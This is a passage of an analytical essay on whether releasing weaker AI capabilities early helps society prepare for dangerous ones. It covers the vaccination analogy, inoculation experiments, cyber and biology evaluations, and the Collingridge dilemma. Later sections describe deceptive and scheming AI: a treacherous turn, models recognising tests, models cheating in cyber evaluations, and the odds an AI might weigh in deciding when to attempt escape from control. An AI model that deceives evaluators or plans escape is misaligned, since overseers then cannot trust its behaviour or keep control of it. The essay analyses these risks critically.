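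OpenAI's competitors seem to have gained little from the technical details. The project estimated that publishing all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 saves an imitator about 8 percent of the computing cost. The competitors learned more from the demonstration that a very large model trained on a lot of text becomes much more capable. Some researchers concerned about risk thought this made the GPT-3 paper more dangerous than the model. But public excitement took off only when people with access began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do. The project could not separate the effects of the paper, the excitement and inside knowledge. The distinction matters because a company can withhold a product and still publish the paper, and staff can talk even if it releases neither.

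Neither case is much evidence about AI as a research tool, because GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT could do little AI research. For current models, use in research may be the main way that release brings the strong form forward. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that developers could block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. If the block worked, *x* would fall and the public could still see and use the model. But a leading developer can use its own model for research whether or not it releases it. Public access mainly helps the companies that are behind, so its effect on the arrival date depends on whether one of them overtakes the leader or scares it into moving faster.

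### Whether holding back stores up a larger jump

Some people accept that a release speeds up AI in the short term but deny that it brings the strong form much closer. They argue that restraint creates an overhang, a stock of unused potential that can later be turned into capability quickly. On this view, a release uses up potential that would otherwise have produced a sudden jump later.

Christiano describes two overhangs, one in awareness and one in spending. If developers avoid making models useful, people underestimate AI for longer and then change course abruptly when they realise their mistake. If developers hold back on spending, they can later increase it faster from a lower starting point. He would much prefer a world where training transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because spending would have less room to grow. If nobody could spend more than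 $100 billion on training a model, a developer now spending $1 billion could still multiply its budget by 100, but one spending $10 billion could multiply it only by 10.

He also expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work when they have systems that are close to being dangerous, since they can then study deception and similar failures directly. More time with such systems would be worth having even if it meant less time now. He concludes that these effects cancel most, though not all, of the benefit of slowing AI by avoiding RLHF.

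GPT-3 shows that an overhang can exist. Rethink Priorities thought it came early mostly because OpenAI was willing to pay for more computing than other developers were. The others had left the potential of larger computing budgets unused, and GPT-3 surprised the field.

Christiano's argument has weaknesses. One commenter asked him whether it would be better if everyone also decided not to rush later. Unused chips and money produce a jump only if somebody is free to use them, so the size of the jump depends on how a period of restraint ends. A rule that gradually raised the permitted size of models would let developers use these resources gradually, while a voluntary pause that collapsed when one company abandoned it would come much closer to the jump Christiano fears.

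Grace describes a version in which money for hardware grows by a certain amount each year. Faster progress now would then mean slower progress later. Powerful AI would arrive on the same date, but society would have more time with systems that are informative and not yet catastrophic. In the notation above, *x* would be zero. This works only if the release does not increase the money available, and Christiano and Habryka agreed that ChatGPT did increase it. Some of the resulting progress was therefore additional rather than brought forward from later.

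Grace also mentions that smoother progress makes it harder for one party to get far ahead. She finds all these arguments plausible but thinks they "could basically all go either way". The argument about public awareness seems the strongest, because a release does correct the public's underestimate of what the models can do. But it supports only letting people see those abilities, which is a much weaker conclusion than saying faster progress is harmless.

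### Why nobody has measured *x*

The strong form of most dangerous capabilities has not arrived, so nobody can observe how much sooner it came because of a release. Even after it arrives, there will be only one history to examine, so researchers would have to estimate when both forms would have appeared without the release, while chips, algorithms and investment were also changing for other reasons. Comparing countries where a product launched at different times might help to estimate *a*, because local banks and officials would respond at different times, but it would not reveal *x*, because developers everywhere can react to the first launch.

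Intermediate steps are easier to study. Companies keep dated records of budgets, chip orders, hiring plans and training schedules, so an auditor could compare a rival's plans from the week before an unexpected release with its plans a month later. A lasting increase in investment would suggest more acceleration than a planned purchase made a few months early. Comparing releases that were similar in capability but drew different amounts of attention, such as text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, would help separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the attention.

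A developer could study AI as a research tool by randomly giving some of its researchers the newest model and others the best public one, then comparing how quickly they finished the same kinds of work. The difference would show how much releasing the newest model could help a competitor whose researchers had only public models. Usage logs could show how much AI research outsiders do with a released model, though probably not how much they learn by training their own models on its outputs. Developers hold nearly all of this data, and a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to publish evidence that releasing it helps rivals catch up.

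## What the vaccination analogy requires

Much of the inoculation argument's appeal comes from vaccination, the most familiar case in which a small early exposure protects against a dangerous later one. But some of the reasons vaccines work have no counterpart in how a society deals with AI.

### How a vaccine works

A vaccine contains a weakened or killed germ, a piece of one, or genetic instructions for making such a piece. The essential ingredient is the antigen, a molecular marker that the immune system can recognise. As *Therapeutic and Prophylactic Agents for Viral Diseases* explains, immune cells respond to the antigen by making antibodies, other defences, and long-lived memory cells. If the real germ later arrives with the same marker, the memory cells allow a fast response and the person avoids the disease.

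The dose has to provoke this response without causing the disease, which involves a trade-off between effectiveness and safety. Live attenuated vaccines contain a weakened virus that can still multiply a little. They often protect after a single dose but can have mild to severe side effects, according to *Systems biology applied to vaccine and immunotherapy development*. Inactivated vaccines contain a virus that cannot multiply, so they are safer but generally less effective.

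Protection also has to last until the person meets the real germ, and the germ must not have changed too much by then. *Recent Developments in Vaccine Design* describes protection from live vaccines as potentially lifelong. According to *Systems Biology Approach for Cancer Vaccine Development and Evaluation*, vaccines have worked best against microbes that have stable antigens and cannot evade the immune response.

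### Where AI differs

The first three of the five conditions require society to see the weak form of the capability, recognise the harm and decide to respond. The immune system does the equivalent automatically after vaccination, so the analogy makes the conditions of the inoculation argument look easier to meet than they are.

Society also has no single immune system. An injection in the arm protects the whole body, partly because some memory cells circulate in the blood. When one bank gives up voice logins, other banks are no safer, and they may be worse off if fraudsters target them instead. Society's memory of a threat is also scattered among laws, software, budgets and staff who may leave.

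The weak form of an AI capability keeps improving, partly because people have seen it. Ordinary vaccination has no similar effect, since vaccinating children against measles doesn't improve the virus or bring the next outbreak forward. Criminals can also practise on the weak form, and they may learn faster than banks do.

A defence developed against the weak form may not work against the strong one. OpenAI's detector for text from the smallest GPT-2 model did much worse on text from the largest, and advice to look for visual flaws in early deepfakes similarly went out of date. The closest equivalent to a stable antigen would be something that misuse of the strong form also requires. However good a voice clone becomes, a fraudster still needs somebody to move the money. A rule that staff must ring customers back on a known number should therefore stay useful for longer than a rule about listening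 for robotic speech.

In terms of dose, a published demonstration is a bit like an inactivated vaccine, and a public release is more like a live one. The analogy suggests that releases might teach society more than demonstrations do, but it is not evidence that they do. Vaccine makers can test a dose on volunteers before giving it to millions of people, but there is no way to try out an AI incident on a few societies first.

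The analogy also requires the strong form to arrive before the response has lapsed, which the five conditions leave out. The fifth condition requires only that the strong form come late enough for the response to be in place. If the strong form takes 15 years to arrive, people may have forgotten why they adopted a tedious security procedure and dropped it.

### Vaccinating people against persuasion

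The best experimental tests of weak exposure outside medicine come from psychology. In the early 1960s, William McGuire studied beliefs so widely shared that people had rarely heard them attacked. He compared people who held such beliefs to someone raised in a germ-free environment, with no chance to build up defences. Giving people more arguments for the belief did little good, perhaps because it seemed to belabour the obvious. Mentioning some arguments against the belief and refuting them in detail made people considerably better at resisting a later attack.

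Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist whom Boston Review calls the theory's most influential modern proponent, has applied it with his colleagues to online misinformation. The treatment usually has two parts, which *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes as a warning that somebody may try to mislead you and a refutation of the misleading argument before you encounter it. Because people receive an explanation along with the weak form, the experiments are a better test of explained demonstrations than of AI releases, after which victims often have to work out for themselves what happened.

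*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds. Each used harmless, humorous examples to explain one manipulation technique, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options. Across six randomised studies, 6,464 participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten made-up social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral.

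The videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by a Cohen's *d* of between 0.28 and 0.68. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At a *d* of 0.5, the average person in the treated group does better than about 69 percent of the control group. The effects on what people were willing to share were smaller, at 0.10 to 0.22 in the first five studies, and two of those five effects were not statistically significant.

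The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers received a single question asking which technique a headline used. Across 22,632 answers from viewers and a matched control group, the effect was 0.09 on a related scale for proportions, just below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. This means at most about 4.5 percentage points more correct answers, which may still be worthwhile for a cheap advertisement but is much weaker than immunity.

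### How long the protection lasts

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 people for about a month across five experiments. One experiment used a written message to protect people against a misleading petition about climate science. Its effect fell from a *d* of 0.74 immediately afterwards to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of Bad News, a game in which players learn the tricks of fake news by spreading it themselves, started at 0.78, but by day nine it was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant. A short video had a weaker effect at first, 0.30, but it fell only to 0.23 after 29 days.

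Booster sessions helped when they refreshed people's memory. In the last video experiment, some people watched a second video nine days later. The effect at 29 days was 0.44 for those whose second video repeated how to recognise manipulative language. It was 0.26, hardly better than with no booster, for those whose second video only reminded them that misinformation was a threat. If the same is true of AI, a second frightening incident may do less good than a reminder of what to do about the first. Maertens and colleagues caution that people could misread the comparison with vaccines, because psychological inoculation generally protects less than a vaccine does and wears off faster.

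These results concern individual memory, though, and a software repair does not stop working when people forget about it. The results are most relevant to defences that depend on ordinary people staying alert, such as recognising a scam call.

### More accurate or just more suspicious

A person can catch more false headlines by getting better at telling true from false or by calling more headlines false. Suppose someone sees 100 false and 100 true headlines and rejects 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones. If they reject 75 false headlines after training and still reject 20 true ones, they have become better at telling the two apart. If they reject 75 false headlines and 35 true ones, they are about as good at telling them apart as before, but more suspicious.

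*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, separating the ability to tell true from false from general suspicion. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games made people more suspicious of true and false items alike, but no better at telling them apart. *Good News about Bad News*, a randomised test of the game, had reported an effect of 0.60 on ratings of false headlines. In the reanalysis, its players' shift towards suspicion was 0.47, and their improvement in accuracy was 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

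Van der Linden's side replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It applied the same general approach to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people more accurate without making them more suspicious overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them does not remove it.

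Stafford also mentions an independent study that supports the critics, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024). It tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people, but did not test inoculation. In the United States and Poland, these interventions mostly lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. In Hong Kong, the effects were largely insignificant. In the United States, where the team checked again after a week, the effects had disappeared.

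A closer independent test also found no significant benefit from the game. An earlier Indian study of 1,002 people had found a clear accuracy gain of 0.45, but everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order. The gain was only 0.04, which was not statistically significant, and participants did not become significantly more suspicious either. With 150 people, the study could have missed a small effect but probably not one of 0.45.

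The evidence that these treatments make people more accurate seems better for the videos than for the game, but independent laboratories need to repeat the favourable results. For AI, the difference between accuracy and general suspicion affects the burden of adapting, *a*. People who hang up on every unexpected call from a relative avoid voice-clone scams but also miss real emergencies.

### Whether the lesson carries over

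Laboratory studies usually ask people directly whether a post is manipulative, but people on social media don't get that prompt. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, put the video about emotional language into a simulated feed and recorded what people shared. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts (*d* = 0.16) only when the whole feed consisted of made-up posts designed around emotional language. The effect on sharing disappeared when the researchers mixed in other manipulation techniques or used real tweets.

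McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got a better result by instead teaching people to check general features of a post. They divided 2,430 British participants into a group that received this training, a group that saw warning labels on some of the false posts and a control group. In a simulated feed of real posts, the training cut the odds that a person would like or love misinformation by 59 percent compared with the control group. This figure covers only the false posts, so it doesn't show whether people also became warier of true ones. The protection also varied from post to post, especially for politics and finance.

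Even when researchers choose the weak form, explain it and test people soon afterwards, the protection can depend on how closely the later threat resembles the training. This is a reason for caution about the fourth condition, because a crude AI capability differs from one that could cause a catastrophe much more than a made-up post differs from a real tweet.

### Causing the harm on purpose

*Vaccination against ASI*, an online forum post, takes the analogy to its extreme. Its author expects that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will probably kill everyone. The post proposes deliberately causing a limited AI catastrophe, with destruction on the scale of the Second World War, so that the survivors unite and either build superintelligence much more carefully or decide not to build it. The author admits that this is extremely risky and asks to be proved wrong.

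The case for the proposal depends heavily on its author's pessimism about extinction. Suppose that the planned disaster kills 3 percent of people, has a 5 percent chance of escaping control and killing everyone, and otherwise cuts the later risk of extinction by a third. Someone who puts that later risk at 90 percent would expect the plan to lower the share of humanity killed from 90 percent to about 63, while someone who puts it at 9 percent would expect the plan to raise the share from 9 percent to about 13. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones.

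The plan also requires people to predict reliably how much damage a powerful, hostile AI would do, and to guarantee that it would eventually lose. Its author thinks people lack that control, and anyone who had it would already have solved much of the problem that makes superintelligence frightening. The survivors might also learn the wrong lesson. If people had ordered the AI to do harm, the obvious conclusion would be that the world needs protection from those people, and survivors would learn little about an AI that acts against its developers' wishes. If the plot became known, the public would have good reason to distrust anyone who warned about AI afterwards.

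The moral objection is that the plan would kill an enormous number of people, without their consent, for the benefit of others. A vaccine, by contrast, exposes a person to a small risk mainly for that person's own protection, and it is not supposed to cause the disease. Commenters on the post noted that inventing an enemy to unite humanity is usually a villain's scheme in fiction. One saw some merit in a simulated version but worried that even a simulation might escape and do real damage.

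Few people would deliberately cause a disaster, but a researcher might more easily decide against a safety measure because it would prevent small AI catastrophes that could alarm people into action. This reasoning is suspect because people would die in those catastrophes, while the benefit depends on several guesses about how the public and governments would react. Someone who knows of a measure that would save lives should implement it.

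The choice is less clear for someone deciding what to study for the next several years. A researcher can reasonably avoid a line of research that seems likely to hide the symptoms of a deeper problem, provided they have worked through the reasons for thinking so and do not try to suppress other people's work on it.

Developers could also produce convincing evidence without harming anyone, for example by training copies of a model, each without one of the usual safety methods, and comparing how they behave in a secure test. If one copy began describing plans to break into the developer's servers, that would be an alarming sign of how much safety depended on the missing method.

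## Whether catastrophic capabilities show themselves in weak form first

A secure test like that, or a small loss in the real world, can reveal a danger only if a weaker version of it already exists. A precursor in tests is a laboratory or simulation result showing that an AI system can do part of something dangerous. A precursor in harm is an actual, limited loss. The inoculation argument relies mainly on precursors in harm, but a capability can improve steadily in tests while the harm it causes stays near zero and then jumps.

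### An attack with 32 steps

If a cyberattack has 32 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*³². As *p* increases, the average number of steps completed before the first failure rises much more gradually than the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Whole attack succeeds |
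|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 95 to 99 percent would look like a modest gain in tests of single steps, but it would make successful attacks almost four times as common. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate the longest task that a system has an even chance of finishing. The length is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 7 steps at 90 percent, 14 at 95 percent and 69 at 99 percent.

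The assumptions are that the success rate stays constant and that a single error is fatal. Sinha and colleagues tested the first by giving language models a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. The best model that answered without reasoning first was nearly perfect at the start, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. This was partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and one version of GPT-5 got through more than 2,100 steps.

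Real attackers can also recover from errors. If an attacker notices each failed step and can retry it once with the same odds, the success rate for each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 3 to 72 percent. A bigger computing budget or a better tool for checking the AI's work might be enough to produce this increase, even if the AI has not improved.

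### What happened on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test with the same number of steps, called The Last Ones. The AI starts with access to a simulated company network and has to take it over completely, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten runs.

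If the formula held, an average of 16 steps would mean about 95 percent success per step and a full takeover in roughly one run in five. An average of 22 would mean almost 98 percent per step and a takeover in nearly half the runs. Both models completed the takeover less often than that. Ten runs each are too few for the shortfall to be strong evidence, but the steps are probably not equally hard. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

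AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing the first simulation in six runs out of ten. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three runs out of ten. Anyone tracking only full takeovers would have seen none before April and then a majority within weeks. The average number of steps completed would have given earlier warning, because Opus 4.6, released in February, was already getting halfway.

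Such advance notice does not make the timing easy to predict. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

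The AI security firm Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on individual tasks and found far smaller differences than AISI did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 94 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws. There was almost no improvement in evading detection, where both models succeeded about half the time. Irregular's tests differ from AISI's, so the comparison is loose, but the arithmetic would lead us to expect smaller differences on individual tasks.

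That last figure matters because neither of AISI's networks had people defending it. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error in Zero Energy let them reach protected internal services sooner than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The results show that a precursor exists in tests, but they don't measure how often such an attack would work against a company with a competent security team.

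### Cyberattacks also do partial damage

Cyberattacks give some warning through actual harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Some took services offline or gave the attackers access they could use later. The attackers exploited known weaknesses and had no capabilities beyond those of ordinary criminals, but they worked faster and more persistently, at low cost. Such attacks are close to what proponents of the inoculation argument mean by a weak form.

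The 32-step example is misleading because it counts everything short of a full takeover as failure, when a partial attack can still do damage and make the next attack easier. An intruder who gets through 20 steps may already have stolen passwords or forced the victim to shut down a website. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in tests, one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress of a different model that had attacked the same system earlier.

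The victims may still not know how much AI contributed. Canada's government said intruders in its networks appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The British government called an attack on its benefits department AI-enabled without publicly identifying the tools. Incidents like these can prompt better security, since many of the repairs are the same whoever is attacking, but they are poor evidence of how quickly the strong form is approaching.

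Test results are more useful for that, as long as defenders hear about them before the capability spreads. AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. Tests of frontier models might therefore give defenders a few months' warning before attackers can get something similar without safeguards. That is enough time to repair known flaws, but probably not to replace old systems.

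### Biology may give no small losses

For biological weapons, a partial success is much less likely to hurt anyone. Someone who gets stuck halfway through making a dangerous virus has no victims, and outsiders may never learn of the attempt. The harm could go from nothing to an epidemic once somebody completes the last step.

The best public experiment on whether AI helps novices with this sort of work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half of them the internet and leading language models with their usual safety filters off. The other half had only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without human guidance on tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

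The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. With so few people finishing, the trial was too small to rule out that AI cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

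The results on intermediate steps suggest a different conclusion. The group with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Its success rate at growing cells was 69 percent, compared with 55 percent for the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. According to a statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models often made mistakes about assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

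This result could mean that AI was not much help in 2025, or that it helped people get further through a process that few of them could finish. On the second reading, biology resembles The Last Ones before April 2026, when attempts got further along the chain but were completed no more often. The trial does not show which reading is right, and it is weak evidence about newer models. Either way, counting completed viruses or victims would have missed any weak form of the capability that existed.

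Another problem with tests of biological capability is that they disagree. The best models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that AI gave people at most a modest benefit. Someone who relied on the written tests would have raised the alarm in 2025, but might have waited if they had relied on the trial instead. Laboratory trials are more realistic but slow. This one started in June 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time people were using stronger models.

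### Loss of control and the missing fire alarm

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Some of the best-known writers on AI risk have argued that it would come without clear warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a waiting room. Three quarters of the people waiting alone reported it. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only one person in ten did. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, while smoke under a door does not. He allowed that AI might produce many warning signs, but he did not expect one that would make everyone agree it was time to act.

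The essay mostly questions whether people will recognise weak forms and respond to them, though it is sometimes cited as if it denied that weak forms would appear. People have done better at this than he feared, at least for cyberattacks. AISI says that the jumps it measured in April 2026 prompted international warnings to act, even though they were only test results.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) more directly challenges the idea that dangerous capabilities will be visible early. An AI whose goals its developers would reject has a reason to behave well while it is weak, since they would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. That reason disappears once the AI is too strong for them to stop. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Until it happened, a dangerous AI would look just like a safe one, and people might conclude from a long run of good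 behaviour that smarter systems are safer. He also considered an AI that malfunctions on purpose in some reassuring way. In that case people would learn something false from the weak form, and could be worse prepared than if they had never seen it.

The argument requires an AI to have lasting goals, to understand its situation and to tell when its behaviour has real consequences. Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested the last of these in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by measuring how well models could distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the human comparison group scored 92 percent.

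Agents, AI systems that can use a computer, can also search for clues that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in an isolated environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite attempts to prevent this. Researchers now have dedicated measures of how well models recognise tests, such as *EvalDetectBench* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from work on open models that this ability is not a single skill. If that is right, a model that misses the clues in one kind of test may still notice them in another.

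Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a certain test exposes such a model 80 percent of the time when the model doesn't recognise it. If the model never recognises the test, a clean result lowers their estimate to about 2 percent. But if a dangerous model recognises the test nine times in ten, and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes it only 8 percent of the time, and a clean result leaves the estimate at just over 9 percent.

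Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, and there is plenty of it. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Recognising a test is evidently not enough to make current models behave well in it. That is some evidence against a treacherous turn by these models, though cheating in a test is very different from trying to escape human control.

### Why clumsy attempts might come early

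The main reply to Bostrom is that companies retrain and replace their models every few months, contrary to what his argument seems to assume. A model with unwanted goals therefore can't be sure of keeping them until it is powerful, so it might make a clumsy attempt to achieve them while it still can.

Suppose that such a model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control now and would have a 50 percent chance if it waited, and that a failed attempt is final. Waiting is better unless its goals have less than a 2 percent chance of surviving until then. If each round of retraining had a 50 percent chance of leaving the goals intact, their chance of surviving six rounds would be below 2 percent. But a model that expected its successors to share its goals, or thought it could secretly shape them, would have good reason to wait.

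A model might also try early by mistake. Current systems are very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others, so one could be skilled enough to break into a server but misjudge what its developers would notice. Slow or stalled progress towards very powerful AI would leave more time for such mistakes. People can at least catch AI systems doing serious things that nobody authorised, as they did when agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

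This reply gives good reason to expect some warnings, but less reason to expect representative ones. The attempts people detect will come disproportionately from models that are bad at hiding, and a developer who trains away each visible failure may be left with failures that are harder to see. The warnings may also be ambiguous. An agent that attacks a server might be pursuing its own goal or just taking a shortcut on its assigned task, and these call for different responses.

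### Comparing the four risks

Unlike the other risks, persuasion is common in its weak form and still hard to notice. Researchers can measure it well by having AI argue with some participants and not others, then comparing their opinions. AISI published large-scale experiments on it in December 2025. Outside an experiment, people whose minds an AI has changed usually can't say what they would otherwise have believed. The harm can also increase suddenly. If a chatbot moves one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by one percentage point, which doesn't change who wins most elections but decides a very close one.

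| Risk | Weak form in tests | Weak form in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Clear, though the timing has surprised the testers | Frequent, though AI's part is often unproven |
| Biological attack | Uncertain, because written tests and the laboratory trial disagree | Probably little, because failed attempts may hurt nobody and stay secret |
| Persuasion | Measurable in randomised experiments | Probably widespread, but hard to recognise |
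| Loss of control | Visible in models that misbehave openly, doubtful in models that hide it | Some clumsy incidents, which may not resemble the dangerous case |

The inoculation argument is therefore a much better reason to release cyber capabilities early than biological ones. When a model that can help with cyberattacks becomes public, defenders can at least learn something from the resulting break-ins. If a model that can help with biological weapons becomes public, more people may try to make such weapons, but society would learn little from failed attempts.

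## The Collingridge dilemma and economic models of when to act

Even when a weak form reveals a danger, people may discover it only after they have come to depend on the technology. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He thought that a technology is usually easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

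One of Collingridge's examples was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed how they designed cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those problems were easy to see, decades later, they were hard to fix. Collingridge called the obstacle entrenchment. Other technologies develop around the first one, so changing it means changing them too.

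### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts and instead advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, so that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it before it costs much. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe several related remedies in his work, such as keeping alternatives available. An energy system of many small plants is easier to change than one that depends on a few huge ones, but it loses economies of scale. He warned about projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle.

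For AI, this advice favours offering a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can withdraw it, over letting people download it.

Croy objects that nobody can estimate the cost of flexibility early on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what monitoring it would cost. Deciding how much to spend on flexibility therefore takes some ability to predict, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. AI seems to be one of them, since OpenAI named phishing and impersonation as likely misuses in 2019, before either was a serious problem with its models.

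Genus and Stirling's main criticism is political. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but he did not explain how to identify them in advance or how they would gain influence over more powerful interests. Early release has the same problem, because the people who suffer the small losses are usually not the ones who decided to risk them.

The decades since 1980 have also gone better than the dilemma implies, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way, so regulators can recognise the danger early. A new engine, for instance, may emit known pollutants. Regulation tends to lag behind and then catch up. The article counts this as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. It lists "diffuse, expansive,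 and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the harder cases. General-purpose AI fits that description, although some of its harms, such as impersonating a bank's customer, are familiar.

### Learning sooner and depending sooner

The early arrival of a weak form can ease the dilemma by revealing harm while few people rely on the technology. This helps only if society can still act on what it learns. Early arrival can also make the dilemma worse, because people start relying on the technology sooner. ChatGPT had a huge number of users within two months of its release, long before anyone could have studied its effects on schoolwork.

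A two-stage example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is harmful. If it is, early use causes a loss of 5 and has a 50 percent chance of revealing the problem. Society later loses 100 unless it corrects course. Without early use, nobody finds out in time, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20.

Early use uncovers a real harm in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of cases. If entrenchment blocks the correction 30 percent of the time, society avoids the later loss in 7 percent of cases, which reduces the expected later loss by 7. Early use also causes an expected harm of 0.2 × 5 = 1, so its net benefit is 6. If entrenchment blocks the correction 95 percent of the time, early use reduces the expected later loss by only 0.5, and its net effect is a loss of 0.5.

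In the notation used earlier, *h* is 5, *H* is 100, and *r* is the chance of discovering the harm multiplied by the chance that correction is still possible. Ignoring the cost of adapting, early use is worthwhile if *r* is greater than *h*/*H*, which is 5 percent here. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, entrenchment would have to block correction more than 90 percent of the time to make early use a mistake. The 20 percent chance of harm affects the size of society's gain or loss, but not whether early use is worthwhile.

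The example favors early use because it assumes that people learn nothing without it. Suppose instead that laboratory tests would catch the harm 30 percent of the time, before anyone depended on the technology. The expected loss without early use would then be 14, the same as with early use and 30 percent entrenchment, so early use would be no better than testing alone. Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree about early use largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns.

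### Why waiting might be better

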